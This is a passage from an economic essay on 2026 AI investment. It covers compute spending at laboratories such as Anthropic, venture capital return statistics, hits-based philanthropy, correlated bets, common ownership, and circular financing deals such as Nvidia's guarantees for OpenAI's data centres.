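Anthropic's shortage is also partly a choice. Serving customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, while at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. It could have served more customers by doing less research. Presumably it expected the research to be worth more than the lost sales, which makes sense if new models bring in most of the revenue. But the shortage would be stronger evidence for building more capacity if Anthropic couldn't ease it by moving compute from research to customers.

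### When a rival has a better model

A model can lose most of its value without changing at all, because customers care how good it is compared with the alternatives. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build a theory of the industry around this. With two laboratories that charge the same price, their formula gives the first a market share of

K₁^θ/(K₁^θ + K₂^θ),

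where K₁ and K₂ are the capabilities of the two models and θ measures how much customers care about capability. Equal models split the market. If the second laboratory doubles the capability of its model, the first one's share falls from a half to a third when θ is 1, and to a fifth when θ is 2.

In this theory, a laboratory that stops improving its model loses value even if it leads, and loses more if it has fallen behind. A leader's yearly loss is ordinary wear plus the frontier's rate of advance multiplied by 1 + θ(1 − 1/N), where N is the number of laboratories. With four laboratories and a θ of 2, the multiplier is 2.5. If the frontier advances by 20% a year, a leader's unimproved model loses about half its value each year before ordinary wear.

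Nobody knows the value of θ, but Anthropic's third quarter fits the idea. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes the company's slower growth partly to customers' dislike of several of its models and to a strong new model from OpenAI. He expects growth to recover with Anthropic's next model. A laboratory in that position loses customers immediately but still owes its cloud suppliers the minimum payments.

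The owner of the chips is less exposed than the laboratory. If customers leave Anthropic for OpenAI, Amazon can rent the same machines to OpenAI, provided that its contracts allow it and the chips suit OpenAI's software. Society is also less exposed, because OpenAI gains the customers that Anthropic loses. The only net gain is the improvement in the model. Zhang and Zhang's depreciation is largely this movement of customers between firms, known as business stealing. It forces laboratories to keep spending to keep their revenue, so the profits of one good year are a poor guide to what a model will earn over its life.

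### Reasoning backwards from the spending

All the evidence so far compares spending with earnings. Wachter and Wachter instead use the spending to infer the 2.7-fold rise in productivity mentioned in the first section.

In their model, a company's ideal amount of capital is proportional to productivity, so if productivity doubles, the company should own twice as much. Before the boom, the five hyperscalers were spending $155 billion a year. If that was just enough to replace 25% of their capital, they owned 155/0.25, or $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they spend a total of $2,452 billion. Let m be the factor by which productivity has risen. The companies have to replace $155 billion of worn-out capital in the first year, expand from 620 to 620m, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

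2,452 = 155 + 620(m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620m.

The solution is m ≈ 2.7. The required return cancels out because it is the same before and after the boom, so m would be about 2.7 whether investors wanted 10% or 25%.

The method assumes that no company overinvests, so higher spending always implies higher productivity, and the method can't distinguish a bubble from a breakthrough. If the five companies had spent twice as much, with no change in the technology, m would have been 4.9.

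The Wachters acknowledge that managers may be collectively too optimistic, as they were about fibre-optic cable in the 1990s, and that racing may push total investment above what any consistent set of beliefs would support. To see how much racing matters, they repeat the exercise for each company as though it expected to be the only survivor. The productivity rise then ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Each company must therefore expect a great deal from AI, but total investment could still be too high because all five could expect to win the same customers.

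The BIS estimates of racing suggest how large the error could be. If actual spending is 1.5 times the efficient level, the efficient amount for 2024–27 is about $1,635 billion, and the equation then gives an m of 1.9. If spending is three times the efficient level, m is 1.2. Combining two such different models is rough, but the same investment figures fit anything from an enormous jump in productivity to a modest one.

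Sales could contradict one prediction of the Wachters' model, that the AI sector's yearly output will grow from about $870 billion before the boom to $2.34 trillion by the end of 2027. That revenue has to come from customers, even if managers' beliefs can explain the spending. But the model's "AI sector" does not match any set of published accounts, so even a large shortfall could be disputed.

### The fall in share prices in autumn 2026

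AI shares dropped 15% between their June peak and late July, according to Mint. The autumn fall was steeper. In the month to October 23, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip makers, lost 14%, and CoreWeave was down more than 38%. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5, The Next Web reported. The chip index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

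Investors had clearly become less willing to pay for a share of AI's future profits, but it is harder to establish why. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) explains that any claim about a bubble tests both whether prices are wrong and whether the analyst's own model of value is right. Suppose a share pays $4 next year and 5% more each year after that, and investors want a return of 9%. The share is worth 4/(0.09 − 0.05), or $100. If investors start to want 10%, it is worth $80, a fall of a fifth with no change in the payments they expect.

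Interest rates do not seem to have caused the fall in AI shares, since government bonds rose in price at the same time. Investors either expected lower profits or wanted more compensation for the risk, and prices alone cannot show which.

Investors still favored some AI companies. Wang and Chen had argued in May that chip makers, cloud companies and laboratories should each be judged separately, and share prices in the autumn support that view. Microsoft's shares rose after its October results. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, and on December 4 they stood about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune. Alphabet's shares fell even though its cloud sales had doubled.

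Share prices also reflect only the profits that owners expect to keep. If competition between cloud companies lowers the price of compute, their shares should fall, but their customers would gain. The fall in share prices would be a private loss, as in the price-war example in the first section.

The fall can still change how much investment is worthwhile. If nervous investors want a return of 18% instead of 15%, the yearly requirement on $1.67 trillion of capital rises from $670 billion to about $720 billion. Some data centres that were worthwhile for their owners in September would then no longer be, even if the investors are wrong to be nervous.

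## Why do investors fund ventures that they expect to fail?

Anthropic raised money for years before its sales came close to its costs. Some of that money came from venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies and count on large gains from a few to cover losses on many others. People who defend AI spending as a venture bet use the same reasoning, which works only under certain conditions.

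### Who supplies the money and who gets paid

NVCA (2026), the trade association of American venture firms, describes the usual venture fund as a partnership that lasts ten years, with a possible extension of a year or two. Pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families supply most of the money but have no say in day-to-day decisions. The venture firm picks the companies and takes a yearly fee, typically 2% of the money promised, plus 20% of the profits, usually once these pass a minimum.

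Carta's *Fund Economics Report 2025*, which draws on about 2,000 private funds, finds that the median terms in venture capital are still a 2% management fee and a 20% share of profits. The median manager contributes 1.7% of the fund's capital.

The fund buys shares, so it can never lose more than it paid for them, even if the company goes bankrupt owing money. If the company succeeds, the shares can rise in value without limit. AngelList, a platform for investing in startups, calls early-stage investing an asymmetric bet for this reason.

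### Twenty bets and one winner

Suppose a fund raises $100 million. Fees take $20 million over ten years, and the managers put the other $80 million into 20 companies, $4 million each.

| Number of companies | Each returns | Total received |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Nothing | $0 |
| 5 | Its stake | $20 million |
| 1 | 5 times its stake | $20 million |
| 1 | 40 times its stake | $160 million |

The fund receives $200 million, or 2.5 times what it invested, although only two of the 20 companies make a profit for it. The 19 investments other than the largest winner cost $76 million and return $40 million, or about 53% of their cost.

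The investors get back less than 2.5 times their money. The fund's profit after fees is $100 million, of which the managers keep $20 million, so the investors receive $180 million for their $100 million. If their money was tied up for seven years on average, that is a return of just under 9% a year. Shares earning 10% a year would have given them $195 million over the same period.

If the largest winner had failed too, the investors would have lost $60 million. The managers would still have collected $20 million in fees and lost about $1 million on their own contribution. Metrick and Yasuda (2010) studied the contracts of 238 venture and buyout funds raised between 1993 and 2006, and estimated that about two-thirds of the managers' expected revenue did not depend on performance. A manager with a bad record may struggle to raise another fund, but not until years later.

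### Choosing bets when one winner pays for the rest

A fund like this should prefer a company with a one-in-20 chance of returning 50 times its stake to one that is certain to double it. The first returns 2.5 times the stake on average, even though it fails 95% of the time. But a fund that makes 20 bets of this kind has a 36% chance of losing all of them, so it needs many bets that do not all depend on the same event.

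Fund managers may like risk more than their investors should, because they take a fifth of any gain but do not refund a fifth of any loss. A fund that is certain to turn $100 million into $150 million has the same average outcome as one that is equally likely to turn it into $300 million or nothing. The managers earn $10 million from the first fund. From the second they earn $40 million half the time, or $20 million on average, and the extra $10 million comes from the investors.

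Rejecting a good company is also a much more expensive mistake than accepting a bad one. In the 20-bet example, accepting a failure costs the fund $4 million, while rejecting the largest winner costs it $156 million. The fund should accept any company with better than a one-in-40 chance of becoming such a winner, even if the company would otherwise be worthless.

Investors remember the winners they missed. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, recount that Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins each put $12.5 million into Google in 1999. Sequoia's stake was worth more than $4 billion when it sold in 2005. David Cowan of Bessemer Ventures had declined even to meet Google's founders, who were working in a friend's garage. Fred Wilson's firm turned down Airbnb because the partners could not picture air mattresses on living-room floors as a substitute for hotels.

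These mistakes cost Bessemer and Wilson's firm a fortune, but society lost little because the two companies they missed raised money elsewhere. Much of the fear of missing a winner is therefore a fear that someone else will own it. The same business stealing leads cloud companies to overbuild, but investors compete for shares instead of customers, mainly by paying higher prices.

Investors can lose money on this strategy if they pay too much for each startup. The median valuation of an American startup raising a seed round, its first substantial funding, rose from $6.7 million in 2019 to $16.0 million in 2025, according to NVCA. If the 20 companies in the example had cost 2.4 times as much and turned out the same, the fund would have made about 1.04 times its money, and its investors would have taken a loss after fees. Startups may have become more promising since 2019, or may now raise seed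 money at a later stage. Either would be a reason to pay more, but the chance of a large winner isn't enough by itself.

### What the returns look like

Wilson has said that he expects to lose everything on a third of his investments, roughly break even on another third, and make most of his profit on the rest. In *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, Levine (2014) admits that he used to describe his own fund the same way, but changed his mind after seeing figures from Correlation Ventures, a firm that chooses investments statistically. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reports the firm's later figures, which were almost identical despite a long boom in share prices.

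| Sample | Period | Share that lost money | Large winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| US startups with venture funding (Kerr and colleagues) | First funded 1985–2009 | 55% | 6% returned over 5 times the investment |
| Investments by eleven early-stage firms (Sahlman) | Published 2010 | 64% | 8% returned over 5 times |
| Over 21,000 financings (Correlation Ventures) | 2004–2013 | Almost two-thirds | About 4% returned over 10 times |
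| Over 27,000 financings (Correlation Ventures) | 2009–2018 | Almost two-thirds | Under 4% returned 10 times or more |

The 6% of startups in the first row produced about half of the gross return, and the 8% in the second produced about 60%. Kerr and colleagues had to guess the value of many acquisitions and dormant companies, though other reasonable guesses gave similar results. Correlation Ventures counts each funding round separately, so a company that fails after four rounds can appear four times.

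Economists call this pattern a power law. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) fits one to these and other data. In its formula, the chance that an investment returns more than x times its cost is

(0.35/x)^1.05,

so each doubling of x roughly halves the chance. An investment has a 33% chance of making any profit, a 3% chance of returning more than 10 times its cost, and a 0.7% chance of returning more than 40 times. By this formula only about one fund in eight would find a 40-fold winner among 20 investments. The fund in the example was lucky.

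The formula also shows why people can disagree about whether venture investing pays. If no investment can return more than 50 times its cost, the average return is about 1.9 times. If the limit is 1,000 times, the average is 2.6, and with no limit it is more than 7. According to the paper, unlimited returns are unrealistic, since the best investments of the past two decades returned between 50 and 1,000 times their cost. The gap between 1.9 and 2.6 depends on about one investment in 180, so a fund could operate for decades without learning which average is right.

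### Paying in stages

The fund described so far makes each investment all at once. In practice, venture firms invest in rounds and can stop when the news is bad. This is called staged financing. With each round, the firm buys an option, meaning the right but not the obligation to invest again once it knows more.

Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. It brings in $100 on average, a loss of $10, so nobody should fund it. Suppose investors can first run a test that has a 10% chance of a good result. If the result is good, the project has a 10% chance of success. Otherwise, it is certain to fail. The overall chance of success is still 1%.

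After a good test result, the project is worth 10% × $10,000 − $110, or $890. Before the test, the investor has a one-in-ten chance of that result, and that chance is worth $89. The project is therefore worth starting if the test costs less than $89.

To see where the value comes from, let K be the cost of finishing the project, p the chance of a good result, and c the cost of the test. Testing first improves the investor's expected profit by

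(1 − p)K − c.

The test saves the $110 in 90% of cases, which is worth $99 on average. That turns an expected loss of $10 into an expected profit of $89, minus the cost of the test.

If the test costs $20, funding 100 such projects costs $2,000 for the tests and about $1,100 for the ten that continue. Together, the projects bring in $10,000 on average. Ninety-nine out of 100 fail, yet the investor makes a good profit and society loses little on each failure. A high failure rate is therefore poor evidence of wasted capital, and the amount spent on each failure before the investor gave up matters more.

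A less informative test is worth less. Suppose half the projects pass and each of those has only a 2% chance of success. The test then saves investors $110 half the time, and the project is worth starting only if the test costs less than $45. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, argue that investors in new technologies have almost no way to learn a venture's potential except through a sequence of investments.

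Venture firms therefore favour industries where early tests are cheap and informative. Amazon's cloud service, launched in 2006, let startups rent computing power for thousands of dollars a month instead of spending millions on servers, according to NVCA. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that investors began to give small amounts to more startups and to abandon more of them. Relatively less innovation took place in complex technologies, where the first experiments cost more and reveal less. Kerr and colleagues write that venture firms learned this from bad experiences with solar power and biofuels, which must be built at full scale before anyone knows whether they work.

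### Do investors in these funds do well?

None of this guarantees a good average return. A fund can spread its money over many companies, stop funding the bad ones and still lose money if it pays too much for its shares or if too few of the companies become very large.

Robert Harris, Tim Jenkinson and Steven Kaplan found that, despite the high failure rates, venture funds had on average beaten public share markets over the long run, even after fees. But a few funds pull up the average, just as a few companies do within a fund. AngelList estimates that an investor who invested in every early-stage deal would do better than about three-quarters of early-stage funds.

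Profits are equally concentrated among the people who make the investments. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) traced the careers of 16,425 American venture capitalists who made at least one investment between 1996 and 2025. Only 38% had ever backed a success, defined as a company that went public, sold for at least five times the capital it had raised, or was valued at $1 billion or more. The top 5% made about 90% of the group's net profits.

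It is hard to tell whether the top 5% are skilled or lucky. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) compared the portfolios of 8,249 investors with portfolios drawn at random from startups of the same year, industry and region. Very successful portfolios were no more common among the real portfolios than among the random ones. However, the study had no data on returns. It measured a startup's success by how much more money it raised in its next round, and counted it as worth nothing if it raised none within three years. A startup that became profitable and needed no more money would therefore count as a failure.

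In *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, Jang and Kaplan (2025) used the records of one firm that had looked at more than 8,000 startups. The companies it invested in did better than those it assessed and rejected, and those did better than the ones it never assessed. So this firm could tell promising startups from poor ones. Ranking the promising ones may be much harder. At another successful firm, Kerr and colleagues found that the scores partners gave companies when they first invested had a correlation of only 0.1 with eventual returns.

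Successful venture firms tend to stay successful. *Has Persistence Persisted in Private Equity?*, by Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, found that a venture firm's past results help predict how its next fund will do, even using only what investors could know when the new fund was raising money. Reputation seems to be part of the reason. Jackson and Strebulaev compared investors who narrowly made the *Forbes* list of the top 100 venture capitalists with others who narrowly missed it. Those on the list went on to make more successful new investments, but their existing investments did no better. The list probably helped them invest in good companies that would have found money anyway, which benefits their own investors but adds little to the economy.

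CFA Institute (2026) argues that funds should try harder to avoid losses, and that cutting failures by 10% would meaningfully raise returns. In the 20-bet example, a 10% cut would prevent 1.3 of the 13 failures. If those investments returned their stakes, the fund would make 2.57 times its money instead of 2.5. Without the 40-fold winner, the same improvement would raise the fund's return from 0.50 to 0.57 times its money, a proportionally larger gain that still leaves a large loss.

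Many investors are still waiting for their money. NVCA reports that from 2022 to 2024 they paid $322 billion more into venture funds than they got back. Much of the profit exists only as valuations of private companies. Economists Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev estimated in 2020 that such valuations are about 50% too high, because they are calculated as if all of a company's shares were worth as much as the newest ones, which usually carry extra rights.

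### Billion-dollar first rounds

American venture investment reached $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 44% more than in any earlier full year, according to NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026). AI companies received 82.7% of it. Most of the money went into a few very large rounds, some for laboratories that had barely started work.

AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised $1.03 billion in a seed round announced in March 2026. It was then a month old and had 12 employees, according to DT Next's *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn*. Project Prometheus, another new company, raised $6.2 billion from Jeff Bezos and others. Jeff Dean, long one of Google's leading engineers, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August. In December, he announced in *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) that it had raised $1.2 billion, or about $28 million for each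 of its 43 people.

LeCun thinks the language models that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on will never lead to truly intelligent machines, and he wants to build systems that learn from the physical world instead. If he is right, his investors own part of something that the larger laboratories lack. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has warned that it is starting with fundamental research and is not the kind of company that can "release a product in three months", according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Investors could therefore wait years before they learn anything from its sales.

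Investors openly say they expect failures. *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital*, published by a16z, one of the largest venture firms, compares good investors to the baseball player Babe Ruth, who was known for both his home runs and his strikeouts. It argues that people's natural dislike of losses makes them worse at venture investing. NVCA quotes David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, as saying in October 2025 that a lot of the capital deployed does not deliver returns.

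At these prices, though, a winner has to be enormous. Investors valued AMI Labs at $3.5 billion before adding their money, more than 200 times the median for a seed round, and at about $4.5 billion afterwards. To return 40 times their stake, the company would have to be worth $181 billion, or about twice that if later rounds halved their share. PitchBook (2026) ranked the payments company Stripe third by value in a mid-2026 list of leading private companies, at an estimated $169 billion, behind only Anthropic and OpenAI.

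Anthropic and OpenAI are the best evidence that the approach can work in AI. PitchBook put Anthropic's latest valuation at $965 billion, after it had raised $124 billion of venture money, and OpenAI's at $852 billion, after it had raised $182 billion. If outside investors owned half of each company (an assumption for illustration), their shares would be worth about $910 billion, and they would have paid $306 billion for them. The gain of about $600 billion would cover the loss of all the venture money invested in the United States in the first nine months of 2026.

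But the gains and losses would go to different investors. Early investors in Anthropic have made many times their money, while those who bought at the latest price had made nothing by the time of PitchBook's list. A fund that invested in neither company doesn't benefit from their success. Most of the gain was also still on paper in June, though there is now a public market for Anthropic's shares.

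NVCA describes 2025 as the first meaningful year of AI startup shutdowns, when AI companies made up 12–20% of closures at most stages of funding. That is a modest share for an industry that received 65% of venture money that year. It is probably weak evidence of how the laboratories founded since will fare, because they have enough cash to survive for some time whether or not their ideas work. PitchBook's *AI Megadeals and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) questions how diversified investors are when so much money goes to so few companies, because investments that fail together cannot offset one another's losses.

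### Hits-based giving

Some charities reason the same way. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, is one example. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky called its approach "hits-based giving" and wrote that it was open to supporting work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected benefit was high enough. In a talk the following year, published by Open Philanthropy (2017), he compared this approach to venture capital, saying that nine bets out of ten can fail "miserably and even comically" as long as the tenth does well enough.

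Research on AI safety suits this approach. A $1 million grant with a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing a $1 trillion disaster would have an expected benefit of $100 million, although it would almost certainly achieve nothing. If the chance were one in a million, the grant would only break even. No funder has a record long enough to tell these two chances apart, so the decision rests on judgement.

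Even much better odds take a long time to check. If each of a funder's grants has a 10% chance of success, there is about a one in ten chance that 22 grants in a row will all fail. A charity also has to decide what counts as a success, whereas a venture fund eventually finds out what its shares sell for. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on a forum about effective charity, proposes a study to count how many of Open Philanthropy's grants have succeeded and offers $1,500 to whoever does it.

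The reasoning suits a charity better than a venture fund in one respect. A charity gains nothing from funding a success itself if someone else would have funded it, so it has no reason to outbid other funders for a project that would go ahead anyway. It should look for projects that nobody else will support.

However, a charity can lose more than its stake. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined the board, in the hope of influencing how OpenAI handled safety. If that made OpenAI more careful, the grant may have been one of the hits. If it mainly helped OpenAI grow and sped up the race, the harm could far exceed $30 million. An ordinary investor in OpenAI could ignore most of that harm, but a funder trying to make AI safer has to count all of it.

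## Does venture reasoning work for AI laboratories and data centres?

The 20-bet fund in the previous section could withstand many failures because its bets did not all depend on the same event, it could stop funding the bad ones, and it could never lose more than it had put in. AI laboratories meet these conditions only in part, and data centres built with long contracts and borrowed money meet few of them. Venture reasoning is therefore a reasonable defence of taking a small stake in a new laboratory, but a poor one for spending a trillion dollars on building data centres.

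### Twenty bets on one assumption

Suppose a fund makes 20 bets, each with a 10% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Now suppose that no bet can succeed unless some shared condition holds, that the condition has a 50% chance of holding, and that each bet then has a 20% chance. Each bet still has a 10% chance overall, and the fund still expects two winners on average. But the chance that all 20 fail is now

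0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 51%.

Making more bets helps only if they are independent. With 100 independent bets, the chance of having no winner is about one in 38,000, but if they all depend on the shared condition, the chance never falls below 50%, however many bets are made.

The average return is the same in both cases, so correlation doesn't by itself make the investment wasteful. Correlation matters because investors who lose everything can't make the next bet, and because companies that get into trouble together all need cash at once. The chance that every bet fails depends heavily on how likely the shared condition is. If the condition had a 90% chance of holding, and each bet's overall chance of success was still 10%, all 20 would fail about 19% of the time.

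Demand is the most obvious condition that AI investments share. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* points out that technology shares, infrastructure funds, private loans and property debt are legally separate investments that may all depend on future demand for AI. An institution that owns all of them may be less diversified than it thinks.

A second condition is that models keep improving as laboratories spend more on compute. If they stopped improving, cheaper open-weight models would catch up and the leading laboratories would lose much of the advantage that customers pay for. The laboratories could save money by training less, but the cloud companies would then lose some of their largest customers. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs might benefit, since it is betting against today's language models. Investing in it is a hedge, but the amount invested is tiny compared with the sums that depend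 on models continuing to improve.

Credit is another shared risk. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School expects the capex of the five hyperscalers to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time (Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*), so they all need outside money at the same time. Borrowing is also getting more expensive. *KI-Anleihen* (2026), a German overview of the market, reports that a long-term bond Meta sold in November paid 2.2 percentage points more than US government debt, about 0.9 points more than a similar Meta bond had paid in April. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that some lenders have become reluctant to take on more AI debt and some borrowers have shelved planned bond sales.

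### Owning every competitor

Bets on rivals for a single prize have the opposite problem, because they cannot all succeed. In the proportional contest described earlier, four firms each spend $187.5 billion for a one-in-four chance at $1 trillion. An investor who backs only the winner gets back 5.3 times the stake, which looks like a venture return. An investor who backs all four is certain to own the winner but spends $750 billion to get $1 trillion, a return of only 1.33 times.

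Adding another bet lowers this portfolio's return. With ten firms, total spending rises to $900 billion and the return falls to 1.11 times the money spent. In an ordinary venture fund, a second winner's gains add to the first's, and another bet with the same odds leaves the average return unchanged.

So far, more than one laboratory has shared in the rewards of the AI race. Investors value both OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion or more, and the two sell to many of the same customers. But an investor who adds up the laboratories' forecasts may count some of those customers twice.

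Someone who owns every competitor would also like them all to spend less. Index funds come close to this position, since managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard are among the largest shareholders of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alike. Economists call this common ownership. Its possible effect is easy to add to the growing-prize example. Suppose managers value each dollar of a rival's profit at w dollars. Four firms then spend a total of

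X = (1.75 − 0.75w)².

| Value placed on a rival's dollar of profit | Total spending | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.06 | 0.44 |
| 20 cents | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| 50 cents | 1.89 | 0.86 |
| $1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shareholders gain from this restraint, but society may not. If firms receive only half the value they create, the best level of spending for society in the example is 4, and common ownership pushes spending further below that level.

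Economists dispute whether managers behave this way. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that common ownership had raised ticket prices on the average American airline route by 3–7%. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the result in 2022 and attributed it to the airlines' market shares rather than to who owned them. Research spending may respond differently from prices. Ángel López and Xavier Vives showed in a 2019 model that shared owners can want more research when rivals learn enough from it.

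There is little sign that shared ownership restrains AI spending. The same index funds own shares in every hyperscaler, yet capex has multiplied, though it might have grown even faster without them. The funds have less reason to object because they also own Nvidia, so part of what Microsoft overspends on chips returns to them as Nvidia's profit. At Meta, they couldn't force a cut in spending because they can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg.

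Cloud companies own stakes in rival laboratories too. Google owns shares in Anthropic, whose models compete with its own. In November 2025, Microsoft, an early backer of OpenAI, announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed at the same time to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft.

A stake like this gives its owner a mild reason to compete less hard. If Google owned 10% of a laboratory, each dollar of profit that Google's own models took from it would be worth 90 cents to Google. But Google also sells compute. If the laboratory wasted an extra dollar on Google's machines, and Google earned the same margin as AWS, Google would make 39 cents on the sale and lose 10 cents on its stake, for a net gain of 29 cents. Google would want the laboratory to economise only if its stake were above 39%.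 Such stakes are therefore more likely to encourage spending on compute than to discourage it.

### Can the investor still stop?

In the earlier example of staged financing, a test spares the investor the $110 cost of a project nine times in ten, which leaves an expected profit of $89 before the cost of the test. Now suppose the investor has to commit a share s of the $110 before seeing the result. The expected profit becomes

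89 − 99s.

If half the cost is committed in advance, the profit falls to $39.50. Once the committed share reaches about 90%, the project isn't worth starting even if the test is free.

Anthropic can cancel only about 4% of its $895 billion of spending commitments at short notice. That figure makes it look more constrained than it is, because it signed most of the commitments after its revenue had grown enormously, and it might be able to sublet capacity it didn't need. But the commitments also make it harder for its investors to stop funding it. A venture fund can usually refuse to join the next round and lose only its earlier stake. If a laboratory needs that round to pay its cloud bills, refusing may destroy the earlier stake, so existing investors may keep funding the laboratory after they have lost confidence in it.

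A laboratory can still escape its commitments through bankruptcy, but its suppliers then bear the losses. Exit clauses in leases work similarly. The BIS describes outside developers that build data centres and lease them to hyperscalers on long contracts with such clauses. A hyperscaler that leaves early saves rent, but the developer is left with the building, and society saves only the resources that have not yet been used.

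Half-built sites are also hard to abandon, even for an owner who ignores the money already spent. Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build, and after spending 60 the owner learns that it will be worth only 50. An owner who had known this at the start would not have built it. But finishing costs another 40 and yields 50, so the owner should carry on. Abandoning the site makes sense only if the finished data centre would be worth less than 40.

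Preparing the site first and buying chips later, as discussed earlier, would preserve some of the option to stop. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $2.2 billion is for the building, $0.4 billion for power and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. A developer who finished the building before ordering any equipment could still avoid about two-thirds of the cost. (At $41 billion per gigawatt, his estimate is about three times what the Wachters assume for a finished campus. His figure for buildings and power alone, $13 billion, falls within their range.)

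A company that waits to order chips may face a long queue. The BIS warns that shortages can amplify overinvestment, because firms sign long contracts to secure future capacity and then stand to lose more if demand falls short. As with the solar and biofuel plants that disappointed venture firms, investors often have to pay for most of an AI campus before its tenant knows how many customers it will have.

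### Lenders do not share the winnings

A shareholder can make up for many failures with one enormous success, but a lender can't. If loans pay 10% interest, a lender needs ten repaid in full to cover one that returns nothing. A portfolio in which nine out of ten investments fail would be disastrous for lenders, however well the tenth did.

Borrowing can also make a bad project attractive to its owners. Suppose a data centre costs 100. Shareholders put in 40 and borrow 60, promising to repay 66. The data centre has a 40% chance of being worth 180 and a 60% chance of being worth 30.

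| | Puts in | Expects to get back | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 40 | 45.6 | +5.6 |
| Lenders | 60 | 44.4 | −15.6 |
| Both together | 100 | 90 | −10 |

The shareholders want to build, although the project is expected to lose money overall. A lender who understood the odds would demand a promised repayment of at least 105 instead of 66. The shareholders would then expect to get back only 30 for the 40 they put in, so the project wouldn't go ahead. Borrowing leads to overinvestment in this example only because lenders charge too little.

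At the start of 2026, share prices implied exceptional future profits for AI companies, while lenders priced them as ordinary borrowers. In *Financing the AI boom*, BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) studied private credit, the loans that investment funds negotiate directly with companies. Loans to AI firms were on average nearly twice as large as other loans, but the interest rate was almost the same, at 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark compared with 6.1. They concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits.

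Lenders have become more careful since then, at least with weaker companies. According to *KI-Anleihen*, insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt against default now costs about $13 a year, and one of its bonds has fallen to 75% of its face value. If lenders recovered 40% after a default, $13 a year would correspond to a yearly default risk of about 22%. The same calculation gives about 6% for Oracle. The true risks are probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for bearing uncertainty. At these prices, CoreWeave's lenders are unlikely to be unknowingly subsidising new projects.

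### How a circular deal works

Suppliers sometimes provide the money that banks won't. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that commits to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in a laboratory, which uses the money to buy $10 billion of chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and a $7 billion gross profit, but it has $3 billion less cash. In effect, it has exchanged chips that cost $3 billion to make for shares in the laboratory.

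The deal can make sense for the chip maker even if the laboratory is risky. If the shares turn out to be worth $5 billion, half of what the chip maker paid, it still comes out $2 billion ahead, provided it had chips to spare. If another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for the same chips, the chip maker has given up $10 billion for shares worth $5 billion. A supplier that says its products are sold out should therefore have another reason to finance its buyers, such as keeping them loyal or helping them secure buildings and power.

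Real arrangements are usually more complicated. SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is developing a data centre campus for OpenAI in Pike County, Ohio. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) traces Nvidia's part through the companies' filings. On August 17, 2026, Nvidia paid $1.5 billion in advance for shares in SB Energy and agreed to support nine buildings with guarantees of up to $105 billion. Nvidia will cover rent and power payments if OpenAI's side defaults, according to Tech Trenches' *22 Cents on the Dollar*.

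SB Energy can show lenders both the lease and the guarantee, so it should be able to borrow more, or more cheaply, than it could with OpenAI's promise alone. The loans help pay for construction, and the finished buildings then need chips, presumably from Nvidia, which records the sale as revenue. Nvidia's money helps create a sale for Nvidia, even though it goes to the customer's landlord rather than to the customer.

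Nvidia owes money under a guarantee only if OpenAI fails to pay its rent. The landlord must first give notice and allow OpenAI time to pay, and Nvidia can check the claim before paying. Each guarantee starts only when its building is ready, and Nvidia expects the first to start after January 2028. As of November 17, 2026, Nvidia had paid nothing under any of them. A landlord can sell a building and keep the right to Nvidia's payments, which would leave the buyer and its lender without a guarantee if OpenAI defaults.

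OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, which is also when Nvidia would be selling fewer chips.

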